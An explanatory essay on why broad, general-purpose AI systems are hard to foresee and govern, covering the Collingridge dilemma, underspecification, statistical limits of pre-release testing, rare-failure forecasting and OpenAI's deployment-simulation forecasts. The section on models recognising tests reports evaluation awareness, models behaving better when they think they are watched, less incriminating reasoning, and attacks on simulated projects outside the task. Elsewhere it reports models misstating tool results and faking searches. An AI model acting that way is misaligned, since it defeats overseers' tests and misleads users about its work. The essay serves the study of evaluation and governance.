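# Why broader and more complex machine learning systems are harder to anticipate and govern

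## Why would broader and more complex systems be harder to govern?

In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of writing out the rules of a task, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs fit the examples. For years most machine learning products did one job each, such as scoring loan applications or flagging suspicious payments, but the leading products now do many. A developer can sell the same language model (a program that learned to produce text by predicting words) to insurers, schools and software firms, and can keep revising it after the sale. Customers can connect it to their own databases and other programs. Many researchers and lawyers argue that the consequences of such systems are harder to foresee, and that laws, tests and company rules therefore work less well on them.

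The argument depends on a system's scope and complexity. Scope is the range of tasks people use the system for, who uses it and in what settings. Complexity is the number of interacting parts, inside the system and around it, whose joint behaviour is hard to infer from the individual parts. This sense of complexity goes back to Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1962 that in a complex system "it is not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole", even for someone who knows the parts and how they interact. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) quotes Simon's definition and applies it to current AI systems.

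### One model, three jobs

Suppose an insurance company puts a language model on its website to answer questions about claims and refunds. Another company built the model by training it. An algorithm hid words in an enormous body of text, had the model guess them, and adjusted the strengths of the connections inside the model to improve its guesses. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this kind of training aims at no particular use. As the model learns to guess well, it forms an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks nobody trained it on. A model like this, trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, including ones its developer did not plan, is called a general-purpose model. The developer usually follows up with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples,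 to make the model better at some tasks.

Deployment means putting a system into use, whether within the developer's organisation or outside it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which one company designs a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model. Before launch, the insurer runs an evaluation, a test of a model's abilities or behaviour. It gives the chatbot a thousand old enquiries to which its staff know the right answers and counts how often the chatbot's answers match. Developers have long tested single-task systems in much this way, and Wang and colleagues explain why the method suited those systems. The task determined what to test for, the evaluator could specify in advance which inputs the system would receive, and other evaluators could repeat the test and compare results.

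Then customers begin to ask whether a new prescription is safe with the tablets they already take, and the insurer lets the chatbot answer. The insurer now faces a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. The model was probably trained on plenty of medical text, so the difference is mainly between the insurer's test and its customers' questions. A high score on refund questions is little evidence that the chatbot can answer questions about drug interactions, where a wrong answer does far more harm.

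Last, the insurer gives the model access to customers' records, email and a pharmacy's ordering system. A model that can plan and act through tools like these is called an agent. A July 2023 roundtable held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Google DeepMind listed tool use, larger memory and interaction between AI systems among the ways developers were extending their models. Agents have since become ordinary products. An error that used to produce incorrect text can now lead to a wrong pharmacy order, and people have less time to step in before it does harm.

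The medical questions broadened the model's scope without changing the system itself, while the tools made the system more complex. Breadth and complexity tend to grow together in commercial products, but they cause different problems.

### The argument in steps

Parts of the argument appear in many works. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. **A wider scope means more situations than anyone can list.** One model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and write code. Wang and colleagues point out that the worries differ each time: discrimination in the first case, unsuitable content in the second, invented facts and leaked confidences in the third, security holes in the fourth. The developer may not know everything the model can do, since, as Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), average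 error falls predictably with size while particular abilities do not appear on schedule. The strength of this step depends on how much tests before release tell about behaviour after it, and on whether developers can predict what a new model will be able to do.

2. **Change after release makes earlier tests stale.** Developers go on fine-tuning models and connecting them to fresh databases while people use them. Customers fine-tune them too, and the builder of the original model need not know how or why. The insurer's thousand enquiries tested a version that may no longer exist. Here the thing to find out is what actually changes when a system keeps learning or its developer updates it.

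3. **Connections let faults spread.** A small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and elsewhere, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one of them can reach every application that depends on it. Even models from different developers may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. How failures travel between connected systems, and how far, is a matter for evidence.

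4. **Rules need someone to say in advance what may go wrong.** An impact assessment (a structured attempt, usually before deployment, to list a system's likely effects on people and plan responses) begins with a list. Legal liability, in most cases, stops at harm that someone could have foreseen. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) finds the same assumption beneath current AI regulation generally: that people can identify the harms, enumerate them and reduce them. Two questions test this step: how laws treat systems with no single purpose, and how much an impact assessment can anticipate.

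5. **So rules fit worse as scope, change and connection grow.** If this is right, a good many failures should have come to light only after deployment. The conclusion also depends on how much releasing a system in stages can reveal, and on whether fast correction can do the work that foresight cannot.

Having many uses makes a model harder to anticipate only if its behaviour on the questions somebody tested is a poor guide to its behaviour on the rest. A bridge designer doesn't need to list every lorry that will cross, because steel behaves alike under like loads and a maximum load covers them all. Wang and colleagues argue that tests of models are often a poor guide. The tasks in standard tests seldom resemble what people do with the models, and different fine-tuning or a different prompt can make one model behave quite differently on what looks like the same task.

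If the argument is sound, its fourth step counts only against rules that work from a list of expected harms. A regulator can also require a firm to report accidents, or to keep the means of withdrawing a product, without knowing what the accident will be. The argument leaves open how well such rules would work.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, observes that developers could not build a narrow system without setting the limits of its task, knowing where its data came from and measuring its behaviour. Inspectors could, in principle, examine all of that. A police force can use a general-purpose model without doing any of it. The paper concludes that the conditions for safety have collapsed and that no better design could restore them. That seems too strong, because the force can still define the task and measure the results before it uses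 the model. A rule could make some of this work compulsory again, though the force would still have to find people able to do the measuring.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The underlying worry is older than today's AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology. These two conditions tend to hold at different times. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify changing it. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

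*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later the effects were obvious, but change had become very hard because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. The insurer in the example could drop its chatbot at almost no cost in the first month, but not after it has closed its call centre and rebuilt its records around the model.

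Collingridge thought early prediction was futile but control was still possible. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small cost. He also advised keeping several options open and managing entrenchment before it sets in. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of the work.

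Croy found a gap in this advice. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring the air either. Choosing what to keep correctable therefore takes some ability to predict. Croy answers that predictability is a matter of degree. For example, the effects of electric cars in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of cars in 1908. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" meant.

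That vagueness matters for general-purpose models. Collingridge pictured a technology that starts out unknown and flexible and ends up known and rigid. The insurer's model can be rigid in one use and unknown in another, because customer service already depends on it when a customer first asks a medical question. The consequences also do not always become clear with time. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, note that even the present effects of AI are hard to assess, because they are spread unevenly across society and coincide with other changes. Bengio and colleagues call governments' version of this problem the evidence dilemma. Rules that come too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

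### Surprise, foreseeability and control

Harm is unforeseen if those responsible did not expect it, and unforeseeable if they could not have expected it with reasonable effort. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that two medicines are safe together when they are not. The insurer may be surprised, but the harm was foreseeable, because any pharmacist could have told it that people would ask such questions and that some answers would be wrong. Now suppose that the model and the pharmacy's ordering system each work as intended, but an unusual interaction between them, which no one had reason to test, doubles a patient's dose. That harm is closer to unforeseeable, though someone might still have foreseen that linking the two systems was risky.

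Whether a harm is foreseeable depends partly on how specifically it is described. Wang and colleagues write that many final uses of a general-purpose model will be "hard, if not impossible, to foresee", and that particular outcomes are probably unforeseeable even when the general field of use is not. The broad kind of harm can still be obvious. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) acknowledges that AI presents some "unknown unknowns", harms that people may not even be able to conceive of yet, but says that many of the potential harms are already known and fall disproportionately on marginalised groups. The number of surprises is therefore weak evidence that foresight was impossible, because it may only mean that nobody looked. Making firms look harder helps with harm they could have foreseen but does little about the rest, for which they need ways to notice damage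 quickly and repair it.

How well people can predict a risk also doesn't determine how well they can control it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, treats knowledge of a risk and the capacity to act on it as separate conditions. Nuclear power and civil aviation are complex, and their rare disasters are hard to calculate in advance, but the article counts both as successes. It gives as reasons that competent organisations run a limited number of plants or highly standardised aircraft, with several layers of protection, and that hardly anyone opposes strict control in principle. In contrast, scientists have known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, but opposing interests have held back controls.

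The article concludes that experience refutes the strongest form of Collingridge's dilemma, in which control is impossible. It is less reassuring about general-purpose models. It counts the risks from general capabilities with a wide range of uses among the hardest to manage, because the harm depends on what people choose to do with them and intervention has to shift from a few makers to a great many users. A general-purpose model can also be complex, as aviation is, but it lacks aviation's advantage of having a single purpose.

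The way a developer releases a model greatly affects how much control it keeps. If the insurer uses the model through the developer's servers, the developer can block medical answers without fully understanding why they go wrong. But if the insurer has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can copy, the developer cannot recall it, even if everyone understands the fault.

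### Reasons to expect the opposite

A broad model might behave more steadily than the narrow systems it replaces, but the record up to late 2025 was mixed. Broad training can plausibly reduce surprises because fewer inputs are unfamiliar to the system. A chatbot trained only on refund questions has no sensible response when a customer mentions chest pain, whereas a model trained on much of the internet may recognise an emergency and tell the customer to call an ambulance. However, Bengio and colleagues describe leading systems that excelled at difficult tasks, failed at some simpler ones, and gave inconsistent outputs for identical inputs.

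There may also be fewer firms to regulate. Thousands of organisations used to build or commission their own narrow systems, and many now rent a model from one of a few developers. Wang and colleagues have doubts about regulating the models themselves, but they grant that these developers are few, hold immense market power and keep control over what they release. A similar concentration helped with governing nuclear power. Concentration makes regulation easier, but it also makes mistakes more harmful because one fault can reach many customers.

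A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it for all customers in a day, whereas a car maker that finds a bad brake has to recall every car. If corrections are that easy, the second half of Collingridge's dilemma applies much less to software. Bengio and colleagues are less hopeful, because fixes disrupt everyone who has built on the model and the measures now available after deployment have limited effect. A hurried fix is also another change after release that somebody has to test.

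Finally, some researchers accept most of the argument but don't think the problem is new. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) points out that people have learned something about what fails from decades of intervening in ecosystems, economies, public health and cities, all of which adapt and respond in ways that defeat simple plans. The paper concedes that the lessons will need adjusting, because AI systems differ from earlier technologies in capability, scale and speed.

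## How much can tests before release tell about behaviour after it?

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, ran on GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The game's developer had fine-tuned the model for fantasy role-playing, so a sensible test of the game would have covered dragons and sword fights. Players found that the right inputs could steer it onto any subject, which Ganguli and colleagues describe as a back door to GPT-3. The game seemed to have one purpose, but it gave players access to the full range of the model's abilities.

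A tester can describe every input a loan-scoring program could receive, because the program accepts only a fixed set of fields, but a language model accepts any text. Fine-tuning makes some replies more likely, but it does not necessarily remove what the model learned earlier. A developer can therefore release a system without knowing how it responds to whole kinds of input that nobody tried. Testers can try only a sample of inputs, and what they can conclude depends on how large the sample is and how closely it resembles what people will type.

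### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that a good score, even on a good sample, can leave much about a model undetermined. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data, much as a set of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. The test score does not distinguish these models, so arbitrary details determine which one the developer gets. One such detail is the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting values.

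One of their experiments used a model that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They produced ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies performed similarly on the standard test, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. The team also compared the calibration of two copies, meaning how well their risk estimates matched the actual frequency of disease. The two were about equally well calibrated for each of the four camera types used in training but differed markedly for the new one. A clinic with the new camera could therefore have received the worse-calibrated copy, and the standard test would not have revealed the problem.

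The effect was larger in ordinary image recognition. Fifty copies of one classifier averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's standard score was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated pictures. The team also trained a hundred versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do, a difference that a buyer could not have detected by comparing the scores.

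Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which the training data are misleading. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Every copy trained on those pictures is likely to learn to rely on the marks, so testing one copy on unmarked skin can reveal the fault in all of them. With underspecification, the faults can differ from copy to copy, so the developer has to test the copy it will release.

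Those models were small by present standards, and later results for language models are mixed. van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, examined fifty training runs of small language models and found that training went much the same way whatever the seed, apart from a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions drifted apart during training, then came back together in the larger models but not in the smallest. They agreed more reliably for common and grammatical words than for rare words and words that carry content.

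Models with the same average score can also give very different answers to individual questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two fine-tuned copies that each score 60% but give matching answers only 20% of the time. This is an extreme case, because two models that each get 60 out of 100 questions right must both be right on at least 20 of them. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found a milder difference in safety behaviour in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Small models with the same data and safety training, but different seeds in the main training run, failed on noticeably different prompts (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.98 for models that shared the main run).

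These results suggest that copies of a language model agree on ordinary inputs but disagree more on unusual ones, which ordinary tests rarely include. If the insurer's supplier retrains its model and reports the same score, the insurer should still repeat its own checks.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests aimed at particular behaviours. A tester can score each group of patients separately, test on data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one detail of an input and see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. These tests work if somebody thinks of the detail that matters. An eye doctor will probably think of the camera, but nobody can list every detail that might matter for a general-purpose model.

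### What a clean record proves

The size of the sample sets a limit of its own, and it is easy to work out. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of messages, and a tester draws n messages independently from the ones people will really send. The chance that all n come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives, for large n,

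p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the model then handles a billion messages a day (an illustrative figure), it could fail up to 300,000 times a day.

| Clean tests in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a billion messages |
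|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | up to 30,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | up to 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 10,000 clean tests do not show that it is. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* to calculate that a failure needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 conversations.

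Whether 300,000 failures a day are acceptable depends on the kind of failure. People will tolerate a model that gets a shop's opening hours wrong, but even a handful of answers that give instructions for a poison may be too many.

The calculation also gives a best case. It assumes that the tests are independent, but a thousand rewordings of one refund question provide much less evidence than a thousand separate questions. It assumes that whoever marks the answers catches every failure. Most importantly, it assumes that the test messages come from the same mix as the real ones. If all the answers to the insurer's thousand enquiries had been right, the test would have bounded the error rate at 0.3% for refund questions but would not have bounded it for questions about medicines.

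### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Running billions of tests is impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from fewer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that some answers that pass a test come closer to failing than others. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

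Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal ninety-nine times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's output for that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sending the query many times and counting. For one specific harmful text, it takes less work to look up the probability that the model assigns to that text. These probabilities show how close each query came to failing, which an ordinary pass-or-fail test does not record.

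Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries most likely to elicit unwanted behaviour. A test with 1,000 queries gives some idea of how bad the worst one in a thousand is. The developer wants to know about the worst one in 100,000 or a million, but the test probably does not contain that query, so the developer has to extrapolate.

For this Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare maxima. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

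ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. They then assume that the highest scores follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, one of three that extreme values settle into under fairly general conditions. For such a distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line once ψ is high enough:

log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The team finds a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. By definition, a share 1/n of queries lies above the score that marks off the worst one in n. Putting 1/n into the left-hand side and solving gives

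ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). (The paper prints b with the opposite sign in its solved formula, but the line before it leads to the version here.)

Suppose a test shows that the worst one in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁴, and the worst one in 1,000 has 1 in 10³. Going to ten times as many queries has reduced the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The formula implies that each further tenfold increase also reduces it by a quarter, to 2.25 for the worst one in 10,000 and about 1.7 for the worst one in 100,000, which is a probability of about 2%. A developer whose worst query in a test of 1,000 failed one time in a thousand should therefore expect a deployment a hundred times larger to include a query that fails one time in fifty.

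The main trial used requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team generated 100,000 queries for each substance and measured their elicitation probabilities, to compare forecasts from small subsets with the true values. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts of the single worst query, across all the test sizes, deployment sizes and models tried, were that close 72% of the time. Underestimates are the worse mistake for safety, and these forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

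A developer can use an estimate that is accurate to within a factor of ten to tell whether a risk is nearer one in a million or one in a thousand, which is often enough to decide whether to fix something before release. Such an estimate is too coarse to show whether a model is slightly safer than the last one.

The team also forecast the chance of at least one failure in a deployment, and found that it can be high even when no single query is likely to fail. For example, if a million queries each independently have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%.

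The method has weaknesses, most of which Jones and colleagues point out. With only ten data points, small errors can noticeably change the fitted line. The largest simulated deployments contained half a million queries, so nobody has checked the extrapolation to billions. Sending each query hundreds of times also takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, have since reduced the number of samples needed by drawing them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference.

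The method's most serious limitation is that it assumes test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. It corrects for a small test but not for an unrepresentative one. Attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a new model. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past use, or from a trial with a limited number of users.

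### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI had a very large record of past use to draw on. In June 2026 it summarised a method called Deployment Simulation in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the full account.

The method takes a user's conversation with the previous model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A grading model then checks each reply against a fixed list of known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave. After release, OpenAI can run the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast's accuracy.

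Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who had allowed their data to be used this way. They left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding product and anything with a file attached. The list had 20 behaviours, from hateful content to telling the user that a task is finished when it isn't.

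The team made the forecasts for three of the models in hindsight. For the fourth, GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the revised forecasts, with some later corrections to the figures they were compared against. That the team had not seen the outcomes matters more than whether the forecasts came before the release.

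Across all the models, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times. If the true rate was 10 bad replies in 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or just under 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger than that. A few of the GPT-5.4 results show the range:

| Behaviour (bad replies per 100,000) | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
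| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, false statements about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. In the last two rows, it predicted a large improvement, but the behaviour got worse.

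Deployment Simulation did better against OpenAI's established method than against a simpler one. The established method uses difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half between one model and the next, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. The simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The team had registered the hypothesis that Deployment Simulation would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, but the data did not support it. The simulation's predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better on average.

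Williams and colleagues answer that many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a guess of "no change" look good. Among the 11 behaviours that did change by at least half, the simulation was closer than that guess for eight. This is a fair point, since developers most need to know about big changes. But a developer learns which behaviours these are only after release. Before then, it has to decide whether to believe a forecast of a large change.

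To find the source of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that any gap between the replay and reality had to come from the simulation. Most of the large errors also appeared in this replay. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering should remove much of the problem.

"Calculator hacking" is the one case where the method could have caught something new. GPT-5.1 tended to use its web browsing tool to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI had no test for this because nobody had imagined it. When the team later ran its automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the audit found the behaviour, so it would have found it before the real release. This suggests that tests can find problems testers haven't thought of, but it is only one example,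 discovered in hindsight, of a fairly common behaviour.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At the assumed billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would occur almost 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. To find such rare failures, OpenAI still relies on people and programs that try to provoke them.

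OpenAI has since used the method for actual releases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released in July, forecast that the new models would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The simulation had improved by then, and replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave rates that differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2. A numerical forecast is valuable largely because it can be checked, but OpenAI could not say how its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 had turned out, because it had changed the procedure too much for a fair comparison.

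### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Current models often write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers can search it for remarks about being tested. If a model behaves better when it writes in its reasoning that it is being tested, a good test result is weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

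Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are. They showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised tests mainly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named solution.py.

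A model that can tell tests from real use when asked may not raise the matter unprompted. In tests designed to provoke scheming, references to a possible alignment test appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. On this evidence, replaying real conversations largely solved the problem of the model bringing up testing unprompted.

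The results were less clear-cut for a stronger model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Coding agents act through tools, and an untested model should not touch live systems, so another model made up the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. In the original work, done by a mix of models, the rate was 0.76%.

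Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in this simulation, compared with 73 for Sol. To check whether test awareness could explain the improvement, OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This check helps, but it can't exclude tasks where a model recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

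Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated more often in its tests, in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo declined to count this as substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model showed awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had only three days for testing.

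Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, and the model attacked simulated open-source projects outside its task. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was fake. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is fake, the result exaggerates the danger. The institute could not yet tell whether this was the case, and it noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking real actions outside their task. Testers who know that a model has recognised a test therefore don't know whether the result overstates or understates the danger.

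### When users change their habits

Even a perfect replay uses conversations that people had with the old model. If the insurer had replayed its first month of conversations through a better model, it would have learned how that model answers questions about refunds. Customers only began to ask about medicines later, so even a replay of every conversation from the first month would contain none of those questions.

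The method also simulates only one reply, so it does not show what the user would have said next, or whether a more persuasive model would have led the user into a different conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement, though conversations with a simulated user may not be a strong test.

The GPT-5 models came out a few months apart and did similar jobs, and behaviour changed slowly enough between them for old conversations to remain a good guide to the next model. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about a sudden jump in capability. OpenAI says that new tools, major product changes, world events and the seasons, among other things, could make past conversations unrepresentative. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model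 and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks.

WildChat is a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with three GPT-5 models and compared the results with real use. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The difference is a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost by using old conversations. An error of 2.44 times is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old from people who had agreed to publication. Estimates from WildChat were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

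The predictions were much less accurate for behaviour connected with agents. Sheahan and Carroll identified six kinds of misbehaviour, mostly involving tools and long tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned, for which the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. People in 2023 rarely used chatbots that way, so their conversations contain few situations where such failures arise. The volunteers probably also differed from ordinary users, so the passage of time doesn't explain the whole gap. But this is the pattern one would expect if old conversations predict behaviour well only for old uses.

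This matters for outside auditors, because only the developers hold recent conversations. An auditor with public data can check ordinary chat reasonably well, but agents poorly. Access to the model's reasoning seems to matter less. When the graders could not see it, the average error for the misalignment behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, which could be due to chance.

### Do better models make more predictable errors?

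Testing gets easier in some respects as models improve. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models trained from different seeds end up agreeing with each other more than smaller ones do, so tests on one copy should better predict how another will behave. Many rates of misbehaviour also hardly change from one release to the next, which is why assuming no change worked so well for GPT-5.4.

A newer model can still be worse in some ways, however. In real use, 13 of the 20 behaviours were more common with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2, though several of the increases were tiny. Calculator hacking and false statements about tools both more than tripled. OpenAI could have predicted only one of these two increases with the methods it had, and nothing about the behaviours themselves suggests in advance which one.

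Safety improvements also make the remaining failures harder to measure. Astra's 34 serious flags came from more than 54,000 simulated tasks. If its successor has half the rate of serious flags, the same simulation will produce about 17, and random variation will be larger relative to that count. A developer needs twice as many tests to measure half the rate with the same relative precision.

Graders may also have less evidence to judge from. Several of the behaviours on OpenAI's list are hard to identify without the model's reasoning. For instance, a reply counts as presenting made-up facts as true when the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains. The count of bad replies could therefore fall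 partly because graders miss more of them.

These studies forecast how often a model fails. They do not measure whether readers can recognise a wrong answer, which the insurer's customers need to do. People usually judge how far to trust someone's answer by how hard the question is, trusting a pharmacist more on common tablets than on obscure ones. That habit is risky with systems that solve difficult problems but make mistakes on easier ones, as Bengio and colleagues described leading models doing. A model that is wrong once in ten thousand answers is safer than one that is wrong once in a hundred, but its users get less practice in noticing its mistakes.

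## Can developers predict what a new model will be able to do?

OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour relied on a finished model, which staff could run on old conversations. A developer planning its next model has nothing to run yet, but it must decide whether to spend a very large sum on training. A regulator may also want to know beforehand whether the model will be able to break into computer networks. Developers can forecast fairly well a new model's average error in predicting a large body of text, but they can infer little from that average about when a particular ability will arrive.

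### Forecasting the average error

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the right token a probability of 50%, and zero if it always gave the right token 100%. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

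Loss falls as developers use bigger models, more data and more computing power. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts how far it will fall. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common version:

L(C) = c / C^γ + h

Here L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. The developer finds the constants c, γ and h by fitting the formula to smaller runs. The constant h is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

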